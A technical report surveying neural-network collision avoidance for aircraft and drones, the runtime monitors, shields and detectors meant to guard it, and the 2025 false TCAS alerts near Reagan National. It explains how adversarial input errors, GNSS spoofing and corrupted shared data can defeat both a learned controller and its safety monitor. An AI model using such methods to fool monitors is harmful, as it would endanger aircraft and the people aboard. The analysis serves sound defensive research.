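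The full module never did better than the better of its two halves. Step 3 may be part of the reason. Picking one of five random answers gives the same odds as running the network once with random units switched off, so voting over 25 runs is no better than voting over five. Dropout on its own therefore makes the agent's choices slightly random. That might help because all the aircraft run the same network, and two of them approaching a crossing might otherwise both speed up. If so, the improvement does not come from measuring the network's uncertainty.

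### Why agreement is weak evidence

These tests involved no attacker. The only measurement errors Guo and colleagues describe are the ones the module itself adds, so the results show how well the agent handles unfamiliar routes, not bad data.

Voting helps when the network is wrong in only a few of the varied copies. Suppose there is one right answer and one wrong one, and each copy independently gives the wrong one with probability $p$. The chance that the majority of five is wrong is

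$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

For $p = 0.2$ this is about 6%, so the vote removes most of the errors. For $p = 0.9$ it is 99%, so the vote makes a wrong answer almost certain. If a network has learned the wrong response to a whole region of states, its answers there will agree with each other, and the module has no other source to compare them with.

Random copies are also a poor test for deliberate errors. If 1% of the possible input errors led to dangerous advice, five random copies would have a 95% chance of missing them all, but an attacker would look for them. Guo and colleagues mention a stricter method by Lütjens, Everett and How, which calculates how bad each action could be for any input error up to a limit, then chooses the action whose worst case is least bad. This covers deliberate errors within the limit, but Guo and colleagues warn that it may be too cautious.

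The module also never raises an alarm. A 3–2 vote has the same effect on the aircraft as a unanimous one, although a designer could easily make a split vote trigger a fallback.

### A separate estimate of safety

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, trained a second network to judge safety. Their agent steers one aircraft across the routes of others, which fly straight at constant speed, by choosing among nine combinations of turning and changing speed. One network scores how well each action helps the aircraft reach its destination, and the other scores how safe the action is. The agent discards every action with a below-average safety score, then takes the remaining action with the best total score.

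This looks like a shield, but the limit is relative. Some action always passes, even if all nine are dangerous.

The agent worked best when it considered only the three nearest aircraft. In 500 simulated flights across ten routes, its NMAC rate was 2.0%, compared with 11.8% for a similar agent without the separate safety estimate. It was less efficient, though, averaging 316 steps per flight instead of 217. When the agents received data on all the aircraft, the safety estimate helped much less, cutting the rate from 15.0% to 11.8%.

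Wang and colleagues then tested the agents against an attacker who knew their networks and could shift their inputs within a small limit. Well-timed errors at a quarter of the time steps caused as many collisions as errors at every step. Most of the ACAS Xu encounters that Krish and colleagues found needed errors at a much larger share of the steps, but their search did not try to minimise that share.

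The agent that performed best in normal flight was also the easiest to exploit, while well-timed errors had little effect on the other three. Wang and colleagues attribute the best agent's vulnerability to the accuracy of its safety estimate, which an attacker with access to it can use to choose when an error would do the most harm. They recommend that designers make such systems easy to explain but keep their inner workings closed to outsiders. Secrecy would make this attack harder, but a defense that depends on it fails once someone leaks or reconstructs the network.

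### Detecting a change in the agent's expectations

A check can also test for a change over time. *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing in Reinforcement Learning Based UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025) simulates a drone that avoids a moving obstacle on its way to a goal. The drone gets its own position from satellite navigation and the obstacle's from ADS-B broadcasts. A spoofing attack makes the drone's reported position drift away from its true position over 50 steps, too gradually for ordinary signal checks to detect.

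The detector uses the agent's critic, a network that estimates how much reward the agent can still expect. At each step $t$, it takes the new estimate $q_t$ and updates the probability that the estimates last changed their pattern $l$ steps ago:

$$P(l_t = l+1) \propto (1-H)\, P(l_{t-1}=l)\, p(q_t \mid \mu_l)$$

$$P(l_t = 0) \propto H \sum_l P(l_{t-1}=l)\, p(q_t \mid \mu_l)$$

Here $H$ is the assumed chance of a change at any step, $\mu_l$ is the average estimate since the supposed change, and $p$ is the probability of the new estimate given that average. The detector raises an alarm when the most probable $l$ is small, meaning that something has changed recently. Under these formulas, the probability of a change at the current step is $H$ whatever the new estimate. Evidence of a change builds up only over the following steps, so the alarm must lag slightly behind the attack.

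In the simulations, this detector was more accurate than conventional signal checks, a learned time-series detector and an older statistical test for change, and it raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer attacks. But the simulated drift followed a fixed pattern and did not adapt to the detector. The critic's estimates can also fall for harmless reasons, such as a real obstacle moving into the path, and the detector would miss an attack that left them unchanged.

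### Switching between hardened agents

Designers can try to make the agent less sensitive to an attack instead of detecting it. In *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace*, Panda and Guo (2025) trained four drone agents, each alongside an opponent that controlled between 10% and 40% of the agent's actions. A selector switches between these four and an ordinary agent.

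The selector learns from disturbances that the system applies to its own inputs. For each agent $k$, it measures the distance $d_k$ between the critic's estimates with and without the disturbance, and gives the agent a score of

$$r_k = \frac{d_{\min}}{d_k}$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance for any of the agents. Agents with higher scores are more likely to fly the drone. The selector gradually discounts old results, because the best agent at one strength of disturbance may not be the best at another.

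In the main test, the attacker knew the network and could alter its inputs within a limit. In 100 flights among four moving obstacles, the switching system completed about 5% more flights without a conflict than an agent trained on disturbed data, and about 10% more than one trained against an opponent that sometimes took control. If each figure comes from a single set of 100 flights, a difference of 5% could easily be due to chance. In a second test, the attacker did not know the network and could only falsify the drone's position. The switching system stayed closer to its route than the alternatives, but Panda and Guo report rewards for this test rather than conflicts.

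Panda and Guo prove that, under certain assumptions, the selector eventually settles on the agent whose estimates shift least. That agent is not necessarily safe, because a critic that ignored its inputs would have a shift of zero and get the best possible score. The proof also assumes that the attack stays constant or changes slowly, and they acknowledge that a fast-changing attack could break this assumption.

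This selector switches from one unverified network to another, so unlike a Simplex monitor, it has no verified fallback. Panda and Guo note that Black-Box Simplex does not directly address cyberattacks.

### Training in stages

Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, gradually hardened a single agent. They started with an agent trained against a weak opponent and disturbed its inputs more strongly at each stage. To keep the agent from losing what it had already learned, they kept the pattern of the critic's errors in predicting reward close to that of the previous stage. The process took a little over two hours and adds no computation in flight.

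The test attacks differed in kind from the training disturbances. The attacker could falsify the drone's satellite position but had no access to its network. With a constant position error, the agent reached its goal within 500 steps in 99–100% of flights, compared with 20–24% for the best of the other hardened agents. A flight that reached the goal could count as a success even if it had a conflict.

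The ordinary agent did better than several of the hardened ones, though much worse than the agent trained in stages. Hardening an agent against one kind of error can therefore make it perform worse under another. The agent trained in stages may have had some advantage, because Panda and colleagues chose which training stage to use from tests of conflict avoidance, and their reported comparison of stages includes a constant position error.

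In another attack, the false position made obstacles seem up to 8 metres further away than they were. Most agents still reached the goal, but the agent trained in stages needed up to 22% fewer steps than the best hardened alternative. It also had the smallest difference between its actual closest distance to an obstacle and the distance its data indicated. Such gradual attacks are still hard to detect, according to a 2026 survey by Zeng and colleagues that the study cites.

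### How success rates compare with proofs

The evidence for all these methods is statistical. If an agent completes $n$ independent test flights without a failure, the highest failure rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 100 flights this is 3%. Julian and colleagues' ACAS Xu networks had an NMAC rate of 1.45 in 10,000, and showing a rate that low would take more than 20,000 flights without an NMAC. Even then, the figure would apply only to the simulated attack, and an attacker does not choose at random from the tested cases.

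Panda and colleagues also offer a theorem that limits how much average reward the agent can lose under a new attack. The theorem requires the critic's errors under that attack to resemble those in the last training stage, which nobody can check for an attack they have not seen. An agent can also earn a good average reward despite a few collisions. The theorem for Black-Box Simplex has conditions too, but if they hold, it rules out every unsafe state, whatever the network does.

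The two kinds of evidence cover different failures, so designers could combine the methods. With a hardened agent, a Simplex monitor or shield would probably have fewer commands to reject, and the monitor would catch the remaining bad ones. The switching and staged-training studies compare their agents only with other agents, so they don't show how much hardening would add to a system that already has a monitor or shield.

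### What should happen after an alarm?

A detector also needs a low rate of false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose an attacker targets one flight in 10,000, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but raises an alarm on 1% of normal flights. It would produce about 100 false alarms for every attack it caught. If each alarm triggered a sudden manoeuvre, crews might switch the detector off, as the F-16 pilot predicted they would if a system pulled up unnecessarily.

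The response to an alarm also has to be safer than ignoring it. Guo and colleagues point out that airliners can't hover or stop while someone investigates. If the alarm means that the network is unsure but the data are sound, a verified backup can take over. But if the reported position may be false, a backup that uses the same position may be no safer than the network. Panda and Guo therefore intend their alarm as a signal to switch to other sensors, which helps only if the aircraft has sensors that the attack has not affected.

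## What happens when the network and its monitor read the same corrupted data?

A monitor can work as designed and still approve a collision course if its data don't match the real encounter. The network, the monitor and the fallback usually take the state from the same source, so one error there can defeat all three, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

Let $s$ be the true state and $z$ the measured one. The network outputs $N(z)$, and the guard issues the advice $G(z, N(z))$. The guard does not use $s$, but the aircraft's motion depends on it. If two encounters produce the same measurements, the guard must give the same advice in both. If no single piece of advice is safe in both, a guard that relies only on those measurements cannot protect the aircraft in both.

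Most proofs about runtime monitors and shields do not cover this problem. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies it in mobile phone networks, where engineers have proposed the same combination of learned controller, monitor and backup. The known guarantees for this design assume either that the monitor has the true state or that its errors are random and occur at a known rate, which an attacker's errors do not. As far as Al-Eryani knows, nobody had previously analysed deliberate corruption of the monitor's inputs in this design.

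### The same wrong altitude in each guard

In the shield illustration, gaining the required 100 feet took 9 seconds, a 5-second delay followed by 4 seconds of climbing or descending at 25 feet per second, so the last safe moment to act was with 9 seconds left. With corrupted data, the intruder could be at the ownship's altitude while the data place it 300 feet higher.

If corrupted data place an intruder 300 feet above the aircraft, a safety net corrects the network's advice to match the table's advice for that false position. The nets that Christensen and colleagues built may even remove some existing protection. *Applying Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation Schemes to Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (Abramson, Refai and colleagues, 2020) notes that ACAS Xu accounts for sensor uncertainty through its weighted candidate states. To do this, it needs the scores that Christensen's nets discard.

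If the reported state is off by 300 feet, a look-ahead monitor starts its simulation from the wrong position. Level flight then appears to keep 300 feet of separation, so the monitor accepts it. In Black-Box Simplex, the main controller, the backup and the monitor all start from the same reported state. The stored plan offers a little protection because the monitor may have checked it before the data was corrupted, but the monitor replaces that plan as soon as a new one passes the check on the false data.

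A shield has the same problem. At 9 seconds it should remove "clear of conflict", but it permits all three advisories because the corrupted data places the intruder 300 feet above. A second later, no advisory can prevent an NMAC, and the shield still permits all three.

False data can also make a safe encounter dangerous. Suppose the intruder is 300 feet above the ownship, but the data show it at the same altitude. With 20 seconds left before closest approach, the shield permits a climb that would gain 375 feet. The ownship would climb through the intruder's altitude and pass only 75 feet above it, whereas without any advice the two would have passed 300 feet apart.

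### Checking every state that fits the measurement

The main remedy is to stop treating the measurement as exact. If engineers know that each measurement $z_j$ is wrong by at most $\varepsilon_j$, the true state must lie in the set

$$S_\varepsilon(z) = \{\, s : |s_j - z_j| \le \varepsilon_j \text{ for every } j \,\}$$

The guard then accepts an advisory only if it can continue safely from every state in this set, so the guard doesn't have to identify the true one.

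Suppose the altitude error is at most 300 feet and the measurement puts the intruder level with the ownship. The intruder could be anywhere from 300 feet below to 300 feet above. To be sure of 100 feet of separation, the ownship must climb or descend by 400 feet, so the last safe moment is

$$5 + \frac{400}{25} = 21 \text{ seconds}$$

before closest approach. At 20 seconds, a climb gains only 375 feet, which leaves 75 feet if the intruder is 300 feet above. A descent fails in the same way if the intruder is 300 feet below, and level flight fails if the two really are at the same altitude. A later measurement might narrow the range, but a constant error would not, so the guard can't count on it.

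The guard has to consider all the intruder's possible altitudes together, because an ordinary shield that checks each one separately would miss the 21-second deadline. With 10 seconds left, the ownship can still escape at each possible altitude, whichever of the three advisories the system gives, so the shield would permit all three. But if the ownship stays level for another second, no single maneuver is safe at every altitude. Staying level fails if the intruder is at the same altitude, climbing fails if it is 25 feet above, and descending fails if it is 25 feet below.

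### Tolerance costs nuisance alerts

With exact data, the ownship can ignore a level intruder that is at least 100 feet above or below. With an error limit of $E$ feet, it can do so only if the measured difference is at least $100 + E$. Each 25 feet of tolerance also moves the last safe moment one second earlier:

| Altitude error limit | Last safe moment for an intruder measured at the same altitude | Measured altitude difference below which the guard must act |
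|---|---|---|
| 0 ft | 9 s | 100 ft |
| 100 ft | 13 s | 200 ft |
| 200 ft | 17 s | 300 ft |
| 300 ft | 21 s | 400 ft |

If level traffic were spread evenly over all altitudes, a 300-foot limit would cause four times as many manoeuvres as exact data would, and most of the extra ones would be unnecessary.

NASA found the same trade-off in DAIDALUS, its conventional detect-and-avoid software for uncrewed aircraft, which warns the pilot earlier than a collision avoidance system would. Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle's *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS* describes how the software turns the stated uncertainty of each position and velocity into error bounds, using formulas checked with a theorem prover. DAIDALUS then adds "phantom" intruders around the measured one and combines the alerts and guidance for all of them.

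Abramson and colleagues tested allowances for sensor error in more than 80,000 simulated encounters with realistic radar noise and no attacker. Larger allowances made the encounters safer but produced more alerts, which added to the pilot's workload. Velocity errors are especially hard to allow for because their effect grows with time. An error of 10 feet per second puts the predicted position off by 300 feet after 30 seconds. DAIDALUS can therefore use a smaller velocity allowance when the aircraft are far apart, which limits early alerts but covers fewer of the possible errors.

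### Errors beyond the limit

In the earlier example, the intruder is at the ownship's altitude, but the data place it 300 feet above. A guard designed for errors of up to 200 feet checks every altitude from 100 to 500 feet above. All of these altitudes give enough separation, so the guard approves "clear of conflict" every second until the aircraft collide.

A 300-foot limit would have included the true altitude, and the guard would have required a descent at least 9 seconds before closest approach. But a 400-foot error would defeat that limit in the same way. A 1,000-foot limit would require a manoeuvre for every level intruder measured within 1,100 feet of the ownship's altitude, up to 49 seconds before closest approach.

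Even that covers only errors in the position of a real, reported aircraft. To also cover nonexistent and missing aircraft, a guard would have to assume that any reported aircraft might not exist and that an unreported one might be anywhere, so it would reject every advisory.

The limit on measurement error can also be wrong. DAIDALUS bases its bounds on uncertainty figures that sensors and ADS-B broadcasts often supply with the measurements. A fault or attack that corrupts the position may leave those figures small. Engineers could instead set a fixed limit by testing the sensor, but those tests measure its ordinary errors, and an attacker could cause larger ones.

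### GUARDIAN

For errors that do stay within a limit, Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, present a guard that accounts for deliberate attacks. They study systems in which one neural network estimates the state from sensor data, such as camera images, and a controller acts on the estimate. The attacker can change each value in the sensor data by up to a known amount $\epsilon$. Small changes in an image can shift the estimate a long way, so GUARDIAN calculates at each step how far the estimate could be off:

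1. It takes every sensor reading within $\epsilon$ of the one received. The uncorrupted reading must be among them.
2. A verification tool calculates bounds on the estimates that the network could produce from those readings.
3. GUARDIAN widens these bounds by the largest error the network makes without an attack. The resulting set $S$ contains the true state.
4. It checks the controller's command $u$ against every state in $S$.

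The check uses a function $V$, calculated before operation, which is at least zero in every state from which the system can stay safe despite disturbances such as wind. The command's score is its worst result:

$$\Phi(S,u) = \min_{s \in S,\; d} V\big(f(s,u,d)\big)$$

where $f$ gives the next state and $d$ is the disturbance. If $\Phi(S,u) \ge 0$, the command passes unchanged. Otherwise, GUARDIAN replaces it with the command that has the highest score.

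Rober and colleagues tested GUARDIAN on three simulated systems, none of which is a collision avoidance system:

- **A taxiing aircraft.** It moves at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline, using a camera. Without the guard, an attack on the images took it off the runway. With the guard, it stayed on. Rober and colleagues also sampled 100,000 paths that the aircraft could have taken given the same measurements, and all of them stayed on the runway. Each step took 0.032 seconds to calculate, and the controller runs every 0.1 seconds.
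- **A point vehicle.** It estimates its position from its distances to four landmarks and must stay inside a 10-metre square. Over twenty runs with each of two landmark layouts, GUARDIAN kept it inside every time, at 0.0042 seconds per step. An ordinary filter that trusted the estimate did not.
- **A system with a single variable.** When Rober and colleagues doubled the error limit, GUARDIAN still kept the system safe, while three competing filters either lost their guarantee for the original safe region or could not find a command.

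A biased estimate can make a filter pass unsafe commands, as the vehicle test illustrates. The test also shows the advantage of recalculating the set at each step. One landmark layout gave poorer information in some places, and GUARDIAN was more cautious there, whereas a filter with one fixed error limit has to be equally cautious everywhere.

### Why a runway is easier than an encounter

GUARDIAN's safety proof allows for moments when no command is safe for every state the aircraft might be in. This happened for about three metres on the runway, when the set of possible positions extended past the edge. GUARDIAN commanded the sharpest right turn available, which was correct wherever the aircraft really was because every possible position near the edge required a right turn.

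The proof requires this kind of agreement, as well as an attack small enough to keep the set of possible states manageable. It would not apply to the vertical encounter at 20 seconds, because a climb is better if the intruder is below and a descent is better if it is above. The same conflict can arise in a horizontal encounter when the error is large enough that the intruder might pass on either side. A guard for collision avoidance therefore has to act before the possible states require opposite manoeuvres.

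Computation would also be harder for ACAS Xu. Rober and colleagues calculate $V$ on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables. Their taxiing aircraft has three variables, and their vehicle has four that split into two separate pairs. ACAS Xu uses seven, and its encounters include an intruder that makes its own decisions.

### Black-Box Simplex with uncertain robots

A look-ahead monitor can use the same remedy by simulating from every possible starting state. The safety theorem for Black-Box Simplex still holds with measurement errors if the monitor accepts only plans that are safe from every state within the error limit of the measured one.

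An earlier paper on the design, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), tested the calculation on seven simulated robots, not on the F-16s. It assumed errors of up to 0.1 in each robot's position and up to 0.1 in its velocity. Only the monitor took these errors into account, not the controllers. For each step of a plan, the monitor calculated a region containing every place that each robot could be.

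On a laptop, this check took about 1.5 milliseconds for all seven robots. When Mehmood and colleagues instead assumed almost exact starting states but added small disturbances at every step, it took about 2 milliseconds. Both times are short enough for a monitor to run the check every cycle.

The regions grow quickly, however, because a stored plan can't correct for the error. After ten steps of 0.3 seconds, each robot could be 0.4 from its predicted position, the original 0.1 plus 0.3 from the velocity error. For two robots, the combined error could be 0.8, nearly half the required separation of 1.7. Mehmood and colleagues reported how long the check took, but not how many more plans it rejected or whether the robots still reached their targets. They also did not include an attacker.

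The F-16 simulations used exact states. Repeating them with errors in those states would be much harder, because the calculation for the robots relied on linear motion and the simulated F-16s move nonlinearly. Each F-16 has 16 variables, so the 15-aircraft case has 240. Mehmood and colleagues doubted that an existing tool for nonlinear systems could handle that many.

### Using the history of measurements

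A guard can often narrow the set of possible states by using earlier measurements. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) built a shield that tracks every state consistent with the agent's observations and actions so far. After each action, it computes where those states could lead and discards the results that don't fit the new observation. It permits an action only if the agent can stay safe from every set of states that might follow, which avoids the mistake of checking each altitude separately.

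The shield was tested on six tasks in small grid worlds, including two in which an agent has to avoid moving robots. Without the shield, one type of agent broke the safety rules an average of 3,153 times per task during training and 1,023 times afterwards, but it never broke them with the shield. In one task, the agent could scan the whole grid instead of moving, and at one point it did so when the shield had blocked two of its moves. A collision avoidance system has a similar option if it can interrogate the intruder's transponder before committing to a manoeuvre.

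Past measurements help much more against random noise than against a constant error. Suppose the intruder stays level and each altitude measurement has an independent error, equally likely to be anywhere within 300 feet of zero. One measurement leaves a 600-foot range of possible altitudes. Ten measurements narrow that range to about 110 feet on average, but if the error is the same every time, the range stays at 600 feet.

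The shield needs a model that includes every possible change of state and the observations that each state can produce. False data can violate that model, and the shield may then rule out the true state and protect the agent only in states it isn't in. If no state fits the data, the model or the data must be wrong, and the shield can raise an alarm. But a false track that moves like a real aircraft would not trigger the alarm.

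### Accepting a small risk

A shield that accounts for every possible state can be very restrictive. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) found that the shield of Carr and colleagues could be too cautious to be usable. The paper's alternative shield also considers how likely each state is. This shield uses labelled data to learn ranges for how often the sensor system mistakes one state for another, and it permits an action only if the action is likely enough to be safe for every error rate in those ranges.

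In Scarbro and Mangal's worked example, an action is safe in only one of two possible states. After an observation, the probability of the safe state lies between 54% and 87%. The shield therefore permits the action if the designer requires 50% confidence, but blocks it at 60%. They tested the method on four problems, including an aircraft taxiing by camera, but the version with a guarantee was too slow for the largest models.

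Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, also studied taxiing. Their shield permits only actions that are safe in every state of a set designed to contain the true state with a chosen probability. When no action qualifies, they suggest ending autonomous control or handing over to a person. That is reasonable on a taxiway, but it would come very late in the last seconds of an encounter.

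These guarantees depend on the sensor making errors as it did when engineers collected the data. Scarbro and Mangal's guarantee holds only if the true error rates lie within the learned ranges. That assumption may be reasonable for fog or glare, but an attacker can cause an error at the worst moment, even if such errors were rare before.

### What an attacker can still do

In Al-Eryani's simulated attack on a six-cell mobile network without measurement noise, a monitor that relied on one possible state never called the backup, and the load left its safe range at step 16. A monitor that checked all possible states called the backup at step 13, and the load never exceeded 58% of the limit. But an attacker can still push the system close enough to the limit to trigger the backup at will, causing unnecessary interruptions.

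Switching to a backup may only reduce performance in a mobile network, but it may be harmful in an aircraft because the backup may choose a climb, descent or turn based on the same false data.

To stay safe without these interruptions, the system needs redundant measurements. Al-Eryani proves that, without measurement noise, a monitor can withstand $q$ corrupted measurement channels only if it could still determine safety after losing any $2q$ of them. If two altitude sources disagree, the monitor can't identify which is wrong, but with a third it can use the two that agree, as long as the attacker controls only one. If engineers know which sources an attacker can reach, and the others are sufficient to assess safety, the monitor can tolerate corruption in all the reachable sources at once.

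When there is too little redundancy to single out the true state, the guard has to go back to checking the whole set of possible states. In *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024) calculate this set exactly for systems with linear dynamics and choose commands that keep every state in the set safe. In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to drones with noisy sensors and tested it in simulation and on real drones.

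### The missing experiment

No public experiment appears to have tested an aircraft collision avoidance network and its guard against an adversary who corrupts the data they both read. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) describes a similar gap for ACAS X itself. According to the survey, the ACAS X decision logic still relies on unverified sensor data, and researchers need to extend formal verification to adversarial inputs.

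The existing studies each cover part of the problem. Krish and colleagues added errors to the ACAS Xu networks' input data but used no guard. Sheikhi and colleagues guarded the same networks but gave them exact data. Rober and colleagues used a guard while attacking the data, but on a runway with no other aircraft.

A direct test would give the same corrupted state to the network, the monitor and the fallback, while simulating the aircraft's motion from the true state. It would need errors within and beyond the guard's limit, and encounters without an attack for comparison. It would also need to count unnecessary manoeuvres, not just NMACs, since a guard could otherwise score well by manoeuvring away from every aircraft it detects.

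## Is a conventional system such as TCAS an independent fallback?

As a fallback for a neural network, TCAS II would be only as independent as the two systems are separate in what they use. It looks like a natural choice because it follows fixed rules and its basic design dates from the 1980s.

### Different logic, different data

A fallback with different logic protects against the network's mistakes, such as the turns into an intruder's path that Bak and Tran found, and one with different data protects against wrong measurements. A rule-based system that receives the same state as the network is independent only in its logic, so it would act on the same wrong measurements.

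The structure of ACAS X makes this arrangement easy to build. *Avoiding airborne collisions by improving surveillance data in the cockpit*, from the European air traffic research programme SESAR, describes two modules in ACAS Xa, the version for airliners. The surveillance and tracking module estimates each intruder's position and motion from raw sensor signals. The threat resolution module uses that estimate to choose a manoeuvre. If engineers replaced the second module with a network and kept the original as the fallback, both would work from the same estimate.

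Even occasional shared failures matter. Suppose the network and the fallback each fail in one dangerous encounter in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, both fail together in one encounter in a million. If a tenth of each system's failures come from shared data and defeat both, the chance becomes

$$0.1 \times \frac{1}{1000} + \left(0.9 \times \frac{1}{1000}\right)^2 \approx \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

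which is about a hundred times higher. An attacker could make it higher still by aiming at the shared data.

The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation, gives an example of two largely independent systems. Short Term Conflict Alert runs on the ground and warns controllers when aircraft are getting too close, while TCAS II runs on board and makes its own measurements. The only data they share are the altitude reports from aircraft transponders, so a transponder that reports the wrong altitude can mislead both.

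### How TCAS II and ACAS X locate an intruder

TCAS II measures an intruder's distance by interrogating its transponder, normally once a second. The replies also give its altitude in steps of 25 or 100 feet. TCAS can then issue a traffic advisory, which only warns the pilot, or a resolution advisory, which tells the pilot how to climb or descend.

Listening to ADS-B broadcasts, which usually give a position from satellite navigation, reduces the number of interrogations on a crowded radio frequency. *TCAS II use of ADS-B surveillance data through hybrid surveillance*, from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, describes how TCAS can do this and still act as an independent monitor:

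1. When a new aircraft appears, TCAS interrogates it and compares the broadcast position with its own measurement.
2. If the two agree, TCAS follows the aircraft through its broadcasts for as long as it is not a threat.
3. When the aircraft becomes a near threat, TCAS returns to regular interrogation and bases its advisories on the replies.

The international standard contains the same safeguard. Under *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022), from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, a system that uses this technique must track every near threat by interrogation. ACAS X may also use broadcasts to calculate its resolution advisories, but only after validating the broadcasts. If a broadcast fails the check, the system must return to its own interrogations.

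ACAS Xu can add a radar on the aircraft, which detects intruders whether or not they carry a transponder. According to EUROCONTROL, the three systems differ as follows:

| | TCAS II | ACAS Xa | ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data behind a resolution advisory | Replies to interrogation | Replies, or validated broadcasts | Replies, validated broadcasts, or radar |
| Response to an aircraft that only broadcasts ADS-B | Does not track it | Traffic advisory at most, as an option | Resolution advisory in certain conditions |
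| Response to an aircraft with neither a transponder nor ADS-B | None | None | Resolution advisory, if the radar detects it |

The systems also require different data about the ownship. ICAO lists the ownship's satellite position and velocity as required inputs for ACAS X but not for TCAS II. Interference with satellite navigation could therefore corrupt a network's inputs without affecting TCAS II's distance measurements. But TCAS II takes the ownship's altitude from the air data computer, which a network on the same aircraft would probably use too.

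### What the check on broadcasts excludes

A false broadcast alone should not trigger a resolution advisory from TCAS II or ACAS Xa. If no transponder replies, TCAS II does not track the supposed aircraft, and ACAS Xa can at most warn the pilot. If a real aircraft broadcasts the wrong position, perhaps because of a navigation fault, the distance implied by that position will usually differ from the measured distance, and the system will use the measured one.

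The check does not rule out false replies to interrogations, because the system uses the replies to check broadcasts but has no equally good source for checking the replies. Altitude is also harder to check than distance, because the intruder's own equipment supplies it in both the reply and the broadcast. Comparing signals cannot reveal an aircraft that does not transmit.

ICAO limits how often a track may fail to match a real aircraft. The limit is 1.2% for older transponders and 0.1% for newer ones with individual addresses. Before the 2022 amendment, the limit for the newer ones was one in a million. These limits cover reflections and interference in ordinary traffic, so they are little help in estimating how often someone could create a false track on purpose.

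Combining two data sources can also introduce new errors. ICAO reports that some TCAS units issued false resolution advisories when they switched from broadcasts to interrogation. Manufacturers have since corrected the fault.

### The false alerts near Reagan National Airport

TCAS does not use a neural network, but on the morning of 1 March 2025 it warned several crews about an aircraft that apparently did not exist. The crews were approaching Runway 19 at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport.

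*Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed reconstruction of the alerts, based on recordings of air traffic control radio and the messages that aircraft automatically broadcast during a resolution advisory. The alerts lasted from 11:09 to 14:10 UTC. Crews reported advisories to descend when they were only about 1,100 to 1,200 feet up. One crew told controllers that "there was something diving straight onto us", according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* (2025).

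Counts of the affected flights differ:

- Longo and colleagues identify ten aircraft, eight with resolution advisories and two with traffic advisories only. Three of the eight broke off their landings and went around.
- A letter from two senior members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) cites an FAA briefing that counted ten resolution advisories and three go-arounds, on commercial and Coast Guard aircraft, in the first week of March.
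- OPSGROUP, an association of flight operators, mentions "several aircraft" and says that six of the incidents occurred within eleven minutes.

All ten flights in the reconstruction have regional airline call signs, so the FAA's count must include at least one aircraft that is missing from the reconstruction.

Other evidence suggested that no aircraft was there. The crews who looked for the intruder saw nothing, although at least two flights had clearance for a visual approach that requires three miles' visibility. A controller told one crew that there was no known traffic between it and the airport. Yet the TCAS data looked orderly, with the intruder at the same pressure altitude, 2,300 feet, in 106 of the 110 messages. That was about 1,950 feet after correction for that day's air pressure. The median distance to the intruder was only 0.2 nautical miles.

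Aireon, a company that tracks aircraft by satellite, ruled out common TCAS errors, such as a unit detecting its own aircraft. It also found that the intruder had not broadcast an identity or position over ADS-B, so the check on broadcasts could not help. The false aircraft appeared in the replies, which TCAS treats as its most reliable data.

OPSGROUP says that all the crews followed the avoidance procedures correctly and that no aircraft lost its required separation from real traffic. The outcome could have been worse if another aircraft had been below one that was descending.

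### Explanations for the alerts

The government attributes the alerts to interference from counter-drone equipment. At a Senate hearing on 27 March, Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the Navy had been improperly testing such equipment in the radio band that TCAS uses, despite a warning from the FAA. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns* records that the FAA's acting head, Chris Rocheleau, confirmed this. According to the House letter of 14 April, the FAA analyzed radio signals and traced the alerts to Secret Service equipment at a nearby military site, and found that the Secret Service had operated the equipment outside the agreed limits and without notice.

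The Secret Service denied involvement, telling FLYING that it "did not conduct any drone system testing in the National Capital Region" that day. The Navy did not respond to the magazine. The Secret Service's statement does not quite contradict the FAA's finding, because equipment can be switched on for reasons other than a test. In their letter, House members ask whether the activation was a test or a response to a possible drone.

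Longo and colleagues argue that the data fit a deliberate injection of false traffic. They rule out faulty equipment because aircraft from two manufacturers, built between 2004 and 2021, all behaved the same way. The reported distances do not match any single fixed position, so a real intruder would have had to fly along with each aircraft in turn, and somebody would probably have seen it. They conclude that a ground transmitter is more likely.

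To locate the transmitter, they wrote a program that starts with many possible positions and gives more weight to those that fit the reported bearings and distances. The most likely position was about 890 metres from the centre of P-56B, a restricted area near the approach path. Two of their figures are easy to misread:

- The likelihood for P-56B was 94.1% of the likelihood at the best position. This is a comparison between two places, and does not mean there is a 94.1% chance that the transmitter was in P-56B.
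- After two encounters, the program had narrowed the search to 4.3 square kilometres, but this is a 33% confidence region. By the program's own estimate, the transmitter was twice as likely to be outside it as inside.

The program draws its regions as ellipses based on a normal distribution, so the area for any confidence level $p$ is proportional to $-\ln(1-p)$. A 95% region from the same two encounters would cover

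$$4.3 \times \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.67} \approx 32 \text{ square kilometres}$$

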